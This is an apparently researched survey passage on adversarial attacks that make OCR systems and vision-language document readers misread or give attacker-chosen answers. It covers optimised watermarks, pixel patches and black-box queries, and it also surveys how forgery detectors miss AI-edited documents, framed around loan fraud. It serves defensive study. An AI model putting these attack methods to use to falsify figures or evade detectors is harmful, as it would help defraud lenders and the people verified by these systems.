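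A small change to the image can cause errors at any stage of an OCR pipeline. If layout analysis misses a line, the recognition network never receives it. If layout analysis merges two columns, the network may read every digit correctly, but the second model may attach a figure to the wrong label and report the year-to-date total as the monthly pay. The stages are less distinct in a vision-language model, and a change in one corner of the page can affect an answer about another corner because the tokens influence one another.

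Nguyen Tien and Le measured how much the second model in a pipeline depends on the boxes around lines of text. They shifted the boxes, keeping at least 60% overlap with the originals, and gave the result to LayoutLMv3, which extracts fields from documents. Shifts optimised with projected gradient descent (PGD) lowered its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong fields, by 13.3 points on a set of forms and 5.6 on a set of receipts. Random shifts lowered it by 7.9 and 0.5. When they also moved the pixels and changed a tenth of the characters, the optimised attack reduced the score by 29.2 points on the forms and 28.2 on the receipts. Optimised shifts also lowered the scores of language models that received only text and box positions, including GPT-4.1 mini, by up to 7.9 points.

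An applicant cannot edit the boxes, because the lender's own software produces them. These figures show how far a layout-analysis error spreads, but not how easily an altered image would cause one.

### Early attacks on OCR

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, attacked the recognition stage of Tesseract, a widely used public OCR program. Its network moves along a line of text in narrow slices and gives each slice a probability for every character, plus a "blank". The program then merges repeated characters and drops the blanks, so "c, a, a, blank, t, t" becomes "cat". Many sequences of slices produce the same text t, and p(t|x) is the sum of their probabilities for image x. To obtain a false text t′, the attack looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

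−c · log p(t′|x′) + ‖x′ − x‖²

The first part falls as the false text becomes more probable, the second grows with the size of the change, and c sets the balance between them.

Researchers altered images of 120 words in 16 fonts to make the text-recognition program Tesseract read each as a word of opposite meaning, such as "fire" for "hire". Depending on the font, Tesseract returned the chosen word 79% to 97% of the time. They also altered a picture of an email so that Tesseract returned "Thursday, May 21" for "Tuesday, May 19" and "50 minutes" for "5 minutes". Such changes to dates and numbers are close to what a dishonest borrower would want.

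The errors also affected software that used the text. Song and Shmatikov altered images of 250 film reviews that a classifier had correctly labelled as positive or negative. The classifier labelled 5% of them correctly when it was given the text Tesseract read from the altered images.

Faint grey noise is easy to see on clean white paper, so Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, altered images only within the shape of a watermark, which people are used to ignoring. In one example, an OCR model misread the driving licence number NHL12506717 as NAL12505717.

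*FAWA* (Chen, Sun and Xu, 2020), a follow-up, reached 100% success in making Calamari, another public OCR model, return chosen words. Placing a grey watermark behind a letter reduced the change needed to disguise it, because the letter stood out less. The watermark had to cover the target letter, and moving it about ten pixels away cut success to below 50% in four of the five fonts. Deleting a letter took less change than replacing or inserting one, because the network treats a blurred letter as a blank.

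Chen and colleagues also found that ordinary watermarks, with no optimisation, cut Calamari's accuracy from 100% to between 53% and 77% in four fonts, and to 6.6% in Courier, which has thin strokes. A study of adversarial watermarks therefore has to show that they reduce accuracy more than ordinary ones do.

All these attacks were white-box, and the altered images rarely made other OCR programs return the attacker's chosen text. Song and Shmatikov's images did not fool other programs, one of which converts every pixel to pure black or white, which removes almost all of the alteration. Tesseract misread more than 80% of Chen and Xu's images but returned the chosen text at most 20% of the time.

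### Choosing the answer on an invoice

Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, attacked two models that answer questions directly from the image, Pix2Struct and Donut. They used 1,000 real invoices, each with five questions. For a given question q and a false answer y*, they looked for the change δ that minimises

L(φ(x + δ), q, y*), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here φ is the resizing and other preparation that the model applies to the image. L is the sum of −log of the probability that the model gives each successive piece of the false answer, so a lower L means the whole answer is more likely. On Donut, L stopped improving before the false answer appeared. The researchers replaced it with the gap between the model's score for its highest-scoring piece of text and its score for the piece they wanted. The gap is zero wherever the wanted piece already has the highest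 score, so only the pieces that are still wrong affect the search.

The full-page attack could change every pixel, by up to 8/255 for Pix2Struct and 32/255 for Donut. The patch attack could change pixels by up to 96/255, but only within a square in the bottom right corner, with sides 15% as long as the page's shorter side. Such a patch is visible, though it might pass for a stamp or a logo.

When only one answer had to change, the full-page attack produced exactly the chosen words almost 100% of the time on Pix2Struct and just under 80% on Donut. The patch did about as well on Pix2Struct but stayed below 20% on Donut. Answers to the other questions about the same invoice changed little. Pintore and colleagues saved each altered invoice as an image file and tested it on a fresh copy of the public model, so the attack at least survives saving and reopening the file.

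Attacks succeeded less often when they had to change several answers at once, and an attempt counted as a success only if every answer came out as chosen. The success rate declined gradually with each added question on Pix2Struct, but was already close to zero with two questions on Donut.

The figures on a payslip depend on one another. If Ana's gross pay is 2,900 euros and the document reader returns a net pay of 8,310, a simple arithmetic check will flag the file. To pass the check, she would also have to change the gross pay, and probably the hourly rate and the year-to-date total.

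The false answers in the experiment were stock phrases such as "No Answer" and "Try later". Pintore and colleagues say that the method extends to any text, including amounts of money, but they did not test amounts. Changing one digit might be easier than producing a whole phrase, because most of the answer is already correct, or harder, because the attack has to make the model misread a clearly printed digit. The near-perfect success rate on Pix2Struct therefore cannot be used to estimate how often the attack would produce a false income.

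Both models are also small and read these invoices poorly even without an attack. Their answers scored 51% and 41% for similarity to the correct ones, which no lender would accept. The attacker also knew the model's weights, how it prepared the image and the exact question it would be asked.

### Watermarks that disrupt almost every answer

An attacker who only wants the document reader to fail does not need to know the question. Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, repeated the word "confidential" diagonally across each page, so that the strokes covered about 8% of it, and optimised only the pixels inside the strokes. Their attack compares each visual token of the altered page, zᵢᵃ, with the corresponding token of the clean page, zᵢᶜ, and in its simplest form minimises the average of

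max(0, cos(zᵢᶜ, zᵢᵃ))

The cosine is 1 when the two tokens point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. When it reaches zero everywhere, the model's internal representation of the page no longer resembles the original. The full version gives extra weight to the regions the attack has disturbed least, because the model may need only one intact region to answer a question.

The test used 1,285 document pages and 5,349 questions, and counted only questions that each model answered correctly on the clean page. With optimised watermarks added, Qwen2.5-VL gave a wrong, irrelevant or missing answer to 96.81% of its questions, and InternVL2.5 to 71.93%. Ordinary watermarks of the same shape caused failures on 4.01% and 8.90% respectively, and random changes of about the same strength inside the same strokes caused failures on 5.21% and 8.29%. Almost all of the damage therefore comes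 from the optimisation rather than from covering up text or adding noise.

Han and colleagues allowed changes of up to half the full brightness range inside the strokes, far more than the invoice study allowed. They relied on the watermark looking normal rather than being invisible. Fifteen volunteers judged whether all the original text on a page was readable, and said yes for 97.9% of the pages altered against Qwen2.5-VL, 97.6% of those altered against InternVL2.5, and 98.4% of those with ordinary watermarks. The volunteers did not have to transcribe anything, so the test could have missed occasional digits they would have misread.

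When the researchers put nearly all of the watermark in blank parts of the page, the attack still succeeded on 99.05% of questions with Qwen2.5-VL, but on only 21.62% with InternVL2.5. They suggest the gap arises because Qwen2.5-VL lets distant parts of the page influence one another, whereas InternVL2.5 first processes the page as separate tiles and a thumbnail. They have not tested this explanation directly, but it fits the difference from FAWA, where a watermark beside the target letter often failed.

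### How a layout error spreads through the page

Han and colleagues also attacked MinerU2.5, a public program that combines the two designs. It uses a vision-language model to find the regions of a page and decide how to process each one, then reads the regions separately. The researchers measured edit distance, the share of the text that someone would have to correct, from 0 for a perfect transcript to 1 for a useless one. Over 1,651 pages, the edit distance was 0.064 with ordinary watermarks and 0.839 with optimised ones.

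To find out which stage had failed, they swapped the layouts of clean and attacked pages on a sample of 200. The attacked page with its own layout had an edit distance of 0.847. Giving the program the attacked pixels with the clean page's layout reduced the distance to 0.072, close to normal, while clean pixels with the attacked layout gave 0.843. The program could still read the characters but was looking for them in the wrong places. It found no regions at all on 37 of the 200 pages, and the average share of the content inside the regions it found fell from 90% to 41%.

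The researchers computed this attack against the layout stage, so it's not surprising that that stage failed. The experiment shows that a layout error alone can ruin the output, but it does not show that the recognition stage would resist an attack aimed at it.

An incomplete transcript is a bigger problem for a lender than an empty one. If layout analysis skips the part of a bank statement that lists repayments on another loan, the remaining text may look normal and Ana's debts will seem smaller. Checking the balances against the transactions would expose most such gaps. The attacker could not control which part of the page disappeared, so an applicant could hide a loan this way only by chance.

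### Attacks on a different model

Han and colleagues computed watermarks on one model and tested them unchanged on another, using 200 pages. Their tests included two versions of LLaVA, another public family of vision-language models.

| Attack computed on | Tested on | Failures with ordinary watermark | Failures with optimised watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 8 billion parameters | InternVL, 2 billion | 12.06% | 50.07% |
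| LLaVA (Mistral version) | LLaVA (Vicuna version) | 24.17% | 66.28% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 3 billion | 6.06% | 17.09% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | InternVL, 8 billion | 9.46% | 12.29% |
| InternVL, 8 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | 5.20% | 11.35% |

The attack transfers well between some closely related document readers but barely at all between different model families. Comparing the output of two readers from different families should therefore catch most of these failures, though an attacker who knew which two were in use could optimise an image to fool both.

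### Why a chosen figure is harder than a wrong one

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, measured how often altered images change a model's reply and how often they make it say what the attacker chose. They altered photographs and screenshots, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, to make four public vision-language models include a particular phrase in their replies, and compared 6,615 pairs of replies to clean and altered images. The attack noticeably changed 66.4% of the replies, but only 0.756% contained anything related to the target that was not already in the clean reply, and only two contained the phrase itself.

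BLIP-2's replies never changed, while those of the other three models changed in at least 99% of cases. The average of 66.4% is therefore not close to the rate for any of the four models.

Liu and Lao used a general method that computes one disturbance for many questions, then loses much of its detail when transferring it to ordinary pictures. An attack computed for one document and one question works far better, as the invoice results show. But it requires the model's weights, and an attacker without them has much less information to work with.

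Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, tried to manage without them. They treated DeepSeek-OCR, a public vision-language document reader, as if they could only submit images and see the text that came back. Their attack makes small random changes in opposite directions, compares the resulting texts, and moves towards whichever is closer to its goal. It measures the similarity of two texts a and b as

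ρ = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

where M is the number of matching characters and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the texts.

In a pilot with up to 181 queries per page, the attack failed on all nine pages where the aim was only to ruin the transcript. Success was strictly defined, requiring a similarity of at most 0.05 between the new text and the original. On a demonstration page outside the pilot, the attack came close to meeting this criterion, and the transcript grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411 as the model repeated itself. Attempts to produce a chosen text on Chinese pages did not change the output.

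The formula helps explain why changing a single digit is difficult. Suppose a payslip has 1,000 characters and the attacker wants to change one digit to an 8. The true text and the desired text already have a similarity of 0.999, and the score stays there until the digit flips. An attacker with the model's weights can see the probability of an 8 rise from 0.1% to 1% and know that the change is working, but an attacker who sees only the output text can't see that progress.

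Most lenders show applicants even less than Sun and colleagues could see. An application form that fills itself in from an uploaded payslip would be an exception, because it shows exactly what the document reader returned. A lender with such a form should limit how often one person can upload a document.

### Resizing, compression and printing

Processing an altered image before it reaches the model can weaken an attack. Han and colleagues shrank their altered pages to at most 1,280 pixels on the longer side. The failure rate on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 97.62% to 16.58%, not far above the 9.09% for ordinary watermarks at that size. Optimising the watermark for several sizes at once raised the rate to 32.89%. InternVL2.5 was much less sensitive to resizing. Its failure rate fell from 72.02% to 48.89%, or to 63.89% with the watermark optimised for several sizes.

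Compression weakens an attack but does not reliably stop it. Heavy JPEG compression reduced the share of lines read as the attacker's chosen text from 61% to 46% for Chen and Xu's basic watermark, and from 92% to 39% for noise spread over the whole image. Stronger blurring, a simple form of image cleaning, cut the share to about 1% for the basic watermark, but the OCR model then misread nearly every line.

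Printing is a bigger obstacle. Song and Shmatikov got one altered word to survive printing and scanning, and Tesseract read "superiority" as "inferiority". But the change had to be about five times as large as in their purely digital examples, and the word was visibly noisy. Tesseract rejects images it rates as too noisy, so most changes strong enough to survive printing never reach the recognition stage. Photographing the page with a phone should make the attack even harder.

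These obstacles do not protect the figures Ana would want to change, because she uploads her payslip and bank statement as PDFs. The lender's software still chooses the resolution at which it turns the page into an image, so the attacker has to guess that resolution correctly or design an alteration that works at several.

### What a lender should take from these results

The experiments make it plausible that someone with a copy of a lender's model could alter a genuine payslip so that the model reports a false income, but none made a current model misreport an amount of money. Song and Shmatikov changed the dates and numbers that an OCR program reported, but the program was from 2018. Pintore and colleagues made models give chosen answers, but not chosen amounts, and Han and colleagues could not choose the answers. Better models have since overtaken even the newest ones tested on documents,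 InternVL2.5 from 2024 and Qwen2.5-VL from 2025.

Newer models are not necessarily safer. Jia and colleagues' attacks succeeded about two-thirds of the time against recent commercial models, but the task was describing photographs. Nguyen Tien and Le gave GPT-4.1 mini text and box positions, not images. Neither group measured how often an altered payslip would make a commercial model return a chosen figure.

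Disruption is the more realistic threat for now, and whether it helps a fraudster depends on what the lender does when the document reader fails. The fraudster gains nothing if a person then examines the original, but can misreport the figures if the lender lets applicants type them in instead.

A lender can measure its own exposure by taking payslips whose figures it knows, altering them with attacks computed on public models related to its own, and running them through its complete system. It should count misreadings that produce the attacker's chosen figure separately from other misreadings, and note how many of the chosen figures also pass the arithmetic checks. A single attack success rate would combine failures that only take up a reviewer's time with failures that could lead to a loan.

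## How software looks for forged documents and what it misses

Document-reading software extracts a forged figure just as it would a true one, so the lender relies on its forgery detector to find signs that somebody changed the page. Those signs depend on the forger's method, and a detector trained on one method can be nearly useless against another.

### Four classes of forgery

Das and colleagues divide forged identity documents into four classes, according to the skill and tools a forger needs.

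An opportunistic forger prints a copy of a card, displays one on a screen, or covers a field in a basic image editor and types over it. A structure-preserving forger knows the card's design and copies a portrait or a line of text from another card of the same type, which keeps the fonts and positions right. In an AI-assisted forgery, a generative model rewrites one part of a genuine card, such as the date of birth, and redraws the background behind it. AI-assisted forgeries also include portraits blended to match two people's faces. In a fully generated forgery, a model produces the entire image, so it may contain no part of a genuine card.

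Das and colleagues rate fully generated documents as the hardest to detect, although making them may take less skill than careful copying. Their survey covers only identity documents, but forged payslips and bank statements fit the same classes.

### What detectors measure, and which forgeries escape

When a camera photographs a screen, its pixel grid overlaps the screen's. If the screen's pixels land 1.05 camera pixels apart, the two grids move in and out of alignment and produce a band every 21 camera pixels, since 1 ÷ (1 − 1/1.05) = 21. Software can detect these moiré bands, and the regular dots that printers leave, by breaking an image down into repeating patterns. This exposes many opportunistic forgeries. But a forger who submits an image file directly leaves no such pattern, and AI-assisted and fully generated forgeries are often submitted that way. The check also doesn't apply to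 Ana's payslip, which she uploads as a PDF.

Compression and noise can reveal a patch from another source. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the detail in each. A patch cut from another JPEG carries traces of its own blocks, which have only a 1 in 64 chance of lining up with those of the new picture. Cameras and scanners also add faint noise. Gardella (2025), in *Scanned documents forensics*, uses a colour error that affects the genuine characters in a scan but not characters inserted later. Structure-preserving forgeries often leave mismatches like these. An AI-assisted edit can smooth them out if the model redraws the whole picture, and a fully generated document has no original part to compare with.

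A pasted figure may also have a sharper or blurrier outline than the text around it, so some detectors measure how abruptly brightness changes at each edge. This works best against manual and copied edits. AI-assisted forgeries can escape it because the new text is blended into the background.

Manual edits often get the font slightly wrong, in height, spacing or stroke thickness. Copying characters from a genuine card of the same type removes this clue, and AI models increasingly learn to match the font. The models are much less reliable outside the Latin alphabet. In 200 attempts at inserting text, Das and colleagues got correctly formed characters in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. Malformed characters are therefore a more useful clue in Bengali documents than in Spanish ones, at least until the generators improve.

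Identity cards also follow a fixed layout, so software can compare the position of every field with a template. Forgeries that preserve the layout pass this check, and a generative model can learn the layout from pictures of genuine cards. Payslips have no common template, so the lender would need other payslips from Ana's employer to know what hers should look like.

Software can also check whether a document's fields agree, which no image-editing technique ensures automatically. A passport repeats the date of birth in the machine-readable lines at the bottom, with a check digit calculated from the date, so editing only the printed date creates a contradiction. Lenders can write such checks as ordinary rules. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) starts with an existing rule-based verification system and tests whether language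 models can write more rules that catch unfamiliar forgeries. However, a careful forger can make the fields agree in any class of forgery, and software that fills every field from the same false record does so automatically.

A PDF offers evidence that a picture does not, because it stores text, fonts and images as separate objects. Some editing programs append changes to the end of the file and leave the earlier version in place, so an investigator may be able to recover the original figure. A replaced number may use a different embedded font from the numbers around it. The metadata may name an image editor where a lender would expect a payroll system. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, reports traces of ordinary editing software in the metadata of sample images from an underground document service.

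Only a change to an existing file leaves that kind of history. A forger who generates a page or fills in a template produces a new file with no earlier version inside it. An honest applicant who scans a paper payslip does the same, so a missing history doesn't show whether a document is genuine. A valid digital signature from the employer or bank would be much stronger evidence, since any later change to the signed content invalidates it.

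### Cards from outside the training set

A detector learns whatever separates the forgeries from the genuine documents in its training data. If all the forgeries came from one printer, it may learn to recognise the printer. Testing it on other documents from the same collection will not expose the problem, because those forgeries came from the same printer.

*Image Generation and Learning Strategy for Deep Document Forgery Detection* (2023) measured how detection changed when one type of forgery at a time was left out of the training data. The researchers scored how closely the area a detector marked overlapped the altered area, with 1 as a perfect score. For replacement text copied from elsewhere, the score was between 0.78 and 0.82 when the training data included that type of forgery, but fell to 0.58 and 0.52 in the two runs that left it out.

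Detectors showed a similar weakness in two identity-card competitions that tested them on unfamiliar datasets. Das and colleagues cite equal error rates of 21.87% and 11.34%. If the lender with 10,000 applicants and 100 forgers used a detector with the lower rate, it would catch about 89 forgeries and flag about 1,123 honest people, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. Detectors trained on companies' large private collections did much better in these competitions than those trained on public data.

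Public data are poor because publishing people's identity cards is usually illegal. Only one of the nine public collections that Das and colleagues list contains images of real identity documents, and it provides them as small anonymised patches. The rest use mock-ups or synthetic cards.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *IDSPACE* that, for a test to be informative, a synthetic card should not only look realistic but also get the same answer from a detector as the real card it imitates. They tuned fonts, noise and sharpness to achieve this, and report 15–45% better agreement than older methods. But one of the collections they tried to match, MIDV-2020, itself consists of mock-ups, so agreement with it may be weak evidence about cards in circulation.

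Das and colleagues tested nine public models on images that none of them had trained on. To make the forgeries, they used AI to replace the text and portraits on 140 card designs, printed the results on plastic and photographed each with four devices. The test set combined these 560 images with 136 images of genuine documents. At the default threshold, the models missed between 24.3% and 37.1% of the forgeries.

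The false-alarm rates varied far more. GPT-5 Mini flagged none of the genuine documents, while a specialised detector called EdgeDoc flagged 76% of them. EdgeDoc was trained on digital edits but tested on printed cards, which may explain why its equal error rate was 47%, barely better than chance. GPT-5 had the lowest equal error rate, at 13.8%.

Lowering the threshold for flagging a document reduces the misses but raises many more false alarms. When Das and colleagues allowed each model to miss only 1% of the forgeries, every model flagged more than 70% of the genuine documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, at 73%, which would mean about 7,200 false alarms among 9,900 honest applicants. The exact figures are uncertain because the test included few genuine documents and four photographs of the same forged card are not independent, but a gap this large is unlikely to be an accident of the sample.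 OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

Looking for groups of suspiciously similar cards may work better against mass-produced forgeries. Das and colleagues describe a study in which software grouped 20,448 real-world Canadian identity cards by visual similarity. Investigators used the groups to find 276 frauds, 222 of which existing detectors had missed. Nobody knows how many frauds both methods missed, but grouping is well suited to catching forgers who reuse templates, because each forged card they sell adds another match to the group.

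### Edits to a face or a line of text

An injected image may lack the physical traces that the printed cards in that test had. Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *FantasyID*. They designed fictional identity cards in ten languages with the faces of real people, printed 362 cards on plastic, and captured each with two phones and an office scanner. They then used generative models to swap faces or rewrite text in the captured images.

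Korshunov and colleagues tested four public detectors, without retraining them, on 300 genuine images and 1,085 edited ones. They set each detector's threshold on a separate set of cards so that it would miss 10% of the attacks in that set.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Genuine cards flagged | AUC for text edits | AUC for face swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 4.9% | 62.0% | 0.995–0.999 | 0.558 |
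| MMFusion | 4.0% | 47.7% | 0.991–0.998 | 0.615 |
| UniFD | 8.3% | 92.7% | 0.435–0.543 | 0.484 |
| FatFormer | 6.5% | 92.3% | 0.423–0.576 | 0.436 |

TruFor and MMFusion almost always scored cards with edited text as more suspicious than genuine cards. But they also flagged about half or more of the genuine cards, because a threshold chosen on one set of cards was much too strict for another. A lender could correct this by choosing the threshold on genuine cards from its own customers, but a looser threshold would let through more face swaps, which neither detector could reliably tell from genuine cards.

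Korshunov and colleagues attribute the difference to how the edits joined the rest of the card. Their text edits left cut-and-paste boundaries, which TruFor and MMFusion are good at finding, while the face-swapping software blurred the new face into its surroundings.

UniFD and FatFormer did badly even on text, probably because they shrink every image to about 224 pixels across before examining it. At that size, a digit 2 millimetres wide and 3 millimetres high on an A4 payslip covers about two pixels by three, so few traces of an edit could survive.

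Das and colleagues report that 26 teams submitted detectors to the 2025 DeepID challenge. The organisers tested them on FantasyID and on a private set of 20,000 real identity documents. A team that had adapted TruFor got the best results on the real documents. No team could locate small text edits finished with Poisson blending, which adjusts the colours of an inserted patch to avoid an abrupt change at its border. On these edits, the correlation between the pixels that the detectors marked and those that had changed was close to zero for every team.

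Kumar, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents*, tried giving the detector a closer view. Their system, FLiD, finds the portrait, the name and the dates on a card, cuts them out and examines each at a higher resolution than a shrunken card would allow. It then scores the card by its most suspicious field:

P(card is genuine) = min(P(face), P(name), P(date of birth), P(issue date), P(expiry date))

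Under this rule, one forged date is enough to flag a card whose other fields are all genuine, whereas an average across the fields would hide it. But the rule also gives every genuine card five chances to be wrongly flagged. If each field had a 5% false-alarm rate and the errors were independent, the rule would flag 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of genuine cards.

FLiD reached an AUC of 0.926 on text edits, 0.834 on face swaps and 0.837 on cards with both. When Kumar and colleagues set the threshold to miss 10% of attacks, it flagged 27% of genuine cards in the text-edit test, 43% in the face-swap test and 47% in the combined test. These false-alarm rates are better than random guessing would give, but far too high for a lender to reject every flagged card automatically.

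The system detected text edits much better when it cropped the text tightly. Its AUC was 0.72 with one broad crop around all the text, 0.93 with automatic crops of single fields and almost 1 with crops drawn by hand. Better software for finding fields might therefore help more than a larger detector.

The comparison with other systems is less convincing. Kumar and colleagues report that a detector examining whole cards did no better than chance, but they trained it from scratch on a small collection, while FLiD started from a network already trained on a large set of photographs. They also report that FLiD was more accurate than TruFor, by 4.7 percentage points on text edits. But accuracy depends on the threshold, and TruFor's AUC on text edits in the original FantasyID test was higher than FLiD's, although the two studies divided the images differently. FLiD has not yet been tested on any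 other collection of cards.

### Receipts, invoices and other financial documents

Financial documents are harder to check in some respects because they have no security printing or fixed layout, and a forger may need to change only one number.

In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 4,061 receipts and forms that a diffusion model, the usual type of AI image generator, had partly rewritten. On these, TruFor's AUC was 0.751, compared with 0.96 on an older collection of edited photographs. A detector built for tampered documents scored 0.563, down from 0.98 on its own test set. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 0.509, although Das and colleagues cite a study in which it was the best of several models at finding edited text on identity cards.

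These failures are more fundamental than the threshold problem in FantasyID, because no threshold can make a detector with an AUC of 0.563 useful. The corresponding author works for a company that sells forgery detection and has an interest in showing that free alternatives fail.

Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), researchers at Chinese universities and the technology company Baidu, found much the same in *Beyond Natural Images*. They first tested whether AI-generated documents are harder to detect than AI-generated photographs. They took 545 genuine images of each kind, made AI versions with the same generators and set every detector to flag 5% of genuine images. The best detector caught 72.7% of the AI photographs but only 59.4% of the AI documents.

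A larger collection, AIGDoc, contains about 27,000 AI-made images from 13 generators. Some were entirely generated, while in others a model had changed an amount, a date or a key term on a real page. Half of the images in each test were genuine, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Nine existing detectors had average accuracies between 50.6% and 70.2%.

Accuracy varied greatly by generator, which the averages don't show. PROBE, the best of the nine, was right on 98.9% of edits by Seedream 5.0-Lite but only 50.4% of edits by Nano-Banana-2, though both generators date from 2026. None of the nine exceeded 55% on Nano-Banana-2's edits. A vendor's advertised 99% accuracy may therefore be true for only one generator, and a lender cannot control which generator a forger uses.

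Detectors did worst on documents that had never been on paper, such as electronic invoices. In a test using such documents edited with the AI model Qwen-Image-Edit, the detector DDA classified only 23.9% of files correctly. With equal numbers of genuine and edited files, accuracy is (catch rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2, so DDA flagged genuine files about 52 percentage points more often than edited ones. DDA was trained on camera pictures, so it probably classified clean electronic pages as abnormal whether or not anyone had edited them. This puts honest applicants at risk of being wrongly flagged, because most lenders receive bank statements in electronic form.

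Even on photographed pages, the right threshold depends on how much text is in the area the detector examines. To keep false alarms at 5%, Fu and colleagues had to set the B-Free detector's threshold at 0.779 for areas without text and 0.214 for areas dense with text. A lender using 0.5 everywhere would flag too many blank margins and miss edits to numbers in dense text.

This threshold shift resolves an apparent contradiction with an earlier benchmark. TextFake reported that dense text makes AI images harder to detect, and Fu and colleagues saw the same effect for several detectors at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Once they adjusted the threshold for each density, most detectors did better on dense text. B-Free caught 58.5% of AI images in the densest areas and 42.7% in areas without text.

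They used this finding to train a detector on the most text-heavy part of each image, which raised its average accuracy from 69.5% to 79.1%. Training on documents instead of ordinary photographs raised it to 85.3%. But the detector was right exactly half the time on Nano-Banana-2's edits to electronic documents.

### Traces outside the edited area

A detector can correctly flag an edited image without finding the edit. Many generators compress the whole picture into a code, change part of the code and rebuild the picture from it. Rebuilding slightly alters every pixel, including those outside the area meant to be edited, and the detector can pick up these alterations instead of the edit itself.

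*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) tested whether detectors depend on this trace. It used 30,000 photographs in three versions: the original, one with an ordinary AI edit, and one with the same edit but the original surroundings. A detector that recognises generated content should flag both edited versions. Two commercial detectors were right 91.4% and 92.6% of the time on the ordinary edits, but only 54.8% and 55.5% when the surroundings were original. DDA's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 58.4%.

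To isolate the cause, Nebioglu and colleagues varied the edited area and its surroundings separately. One well-known detector flagged these shares of the pictures:

| Edited area | Surroundings | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Original | 1% |
| Real | Rebuilt by the generator | 88% |
| Generated | Rebuilt by the generator | 89% |
| Generated | Original | 11% |

Replacing the generated content with real content made almost no difference to the detections, but restoring the surroundings removed most of them, so the detector was responding mainly to the rebuilt surroundings.

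Accuracy fell most on small edits. When the rest of the picture was original, B-Free was still 81.1% accurate overall, but only 56% accurate when the edit covered a fifth of the picture or less. A single digit on an A4 payslip covers about 0.01% of the page.

Retraining helped only a little. A network trained on both kinds of edit reached 69.4% accuracy on edits with original surroundings, and 58.6% when an unfamiliar generator had made them. Nebioglu and colleagues think that more training data alone will not be enough, and that detectors need to be redesigned to judge small areas separately.

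The experiment used ordinary photographs, so nobody knows how large the effect would be on documents, but AIGDoc's best detector may be vulnerable. Fu and colleagues trained it on genuine pages paired with rebuilt copies. The copies contained no false content, so the detector could have learned only the traces of rebuilding. Its 85.3% accuracy may therefore depend on forgers leaving those traces across the page, and some common editing programs already preserve the untouched area automatically.

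The same weakness can hurt honest applicants. The detector in the table flagged 91% of real photographs that had only gone through the rebuilding step. If Ana used an AI tool to brighten a dim photograph of her genuine identity card, such a detector might flag the image as forged.

### Can image generators forge a whole identity card?

Vinogradov doubts that public image generators can forge identity documents well. He asked a range of them to create identity cards, place a card in a realistic scene, replace its portrait and add text. The results often looked plausible at first glance, but on closer inspection he found unreadable lettering, security patterns smoothed into flat colour and portraits without the texture of real engraving or printing. Several models put a bear on Californian driving licences. He concludes that generators used without special preparation pose a limited threat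 where lenders check a card's material and texture.

His evidence is one specialist's judgement of selected examples, and it doesn't include a count of how many forgeries passed a check. Some of his generators dated from 2022 and 2023. He accepts that fraudsters have opened accounts with manipulated documents, which FinCEN's alert also reports.

The two findings can be reconciled because fraudsters don't need a generator to draw a whole card. Vinogradov suspects that underground services such as OnlyFake rely mainly on templates and use AI for portraits, signatures and backgrounds. OnlyFake's creator gave a roughly similar account after his release. Someone who edits the expiry date on a genuine card needs even less from the generator, since the security printing is already there. But Vinogradov found that models damaged nearby patterns and sometimes changed the texture of the whole card,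 so a local edit can still leave signs of tampering.

Image resolution also explains part of the disagreement. Vinogradov looked for tiny printed details that a blurred or heavily compressed phone picture would not show, and he warns that poor pictures hide the evidence an examiner needs. A lender that accepts such pictures loses that evidence, but would recover some of it by asking for a sharper image or a short video of the card tilting under the light.

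Generators have also improved since his study. The results for Nano-Banana-2 show that some recent models can change a number on a photographed page in a way that existing detectors miss. AIGDoc contains ordinary documents such as receipts and invoices, so the results do not show that any model can reproduce a hologram or engraved portrait.

The dispute hardly matters for Ana's payslip, because most of the flaws Vinogradov found were in engraving, security patterns and printed texture, which a PDF payslip doesn't have. A forger only has to produce black digits on a white background, which ordinary software could do long before image generators existed.

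## Matching a face to a document and checking that a live person is present

A thief who cannot forge an identity card convincingly may submit a picture of someone else's genuine card. The card has no forgery to find, so the lender relies on the face match to detect that the applicant is a different person. But the face match gives no protection against a forger who puts his own photo on a card in a false name, because both faces are his.

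The comparison also assumes that the video shows whoever is holding the phone. Lenders use a liveness check to test that assumption.

### How two pictures become one score

Face-matching software finds the face in each picture, crops it, and passes it through a neural network that returns a vector, usually a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the network so that two pictures of one person give vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, even if the lighting or hairstyle differs. The software typically measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between the vectors a and b:

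s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

In a simplified example with three numbers per face, suppose the portrait on Ana's card gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and her selfie gives (0.8, 0.6, 0). Both vectors have length 1, so their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A thief whose face gives (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 against the same card.

The software accepts any pair whose score reaches a threshold. Suppose a lender tests it on five genuine applicants, who score 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.58 and 0.48, and five impostors, who score 0.55, 0.31, 0.22, 0.10 and 0.04. At a threshold of 0.5, the software accepts one impostor (a false match) and rejects one genuine applicant (a false rejection). At 0.6, it rejects all the impostors but also two genuine applicants. At 0.4, it accepts all the genuine applicants and one impostor.

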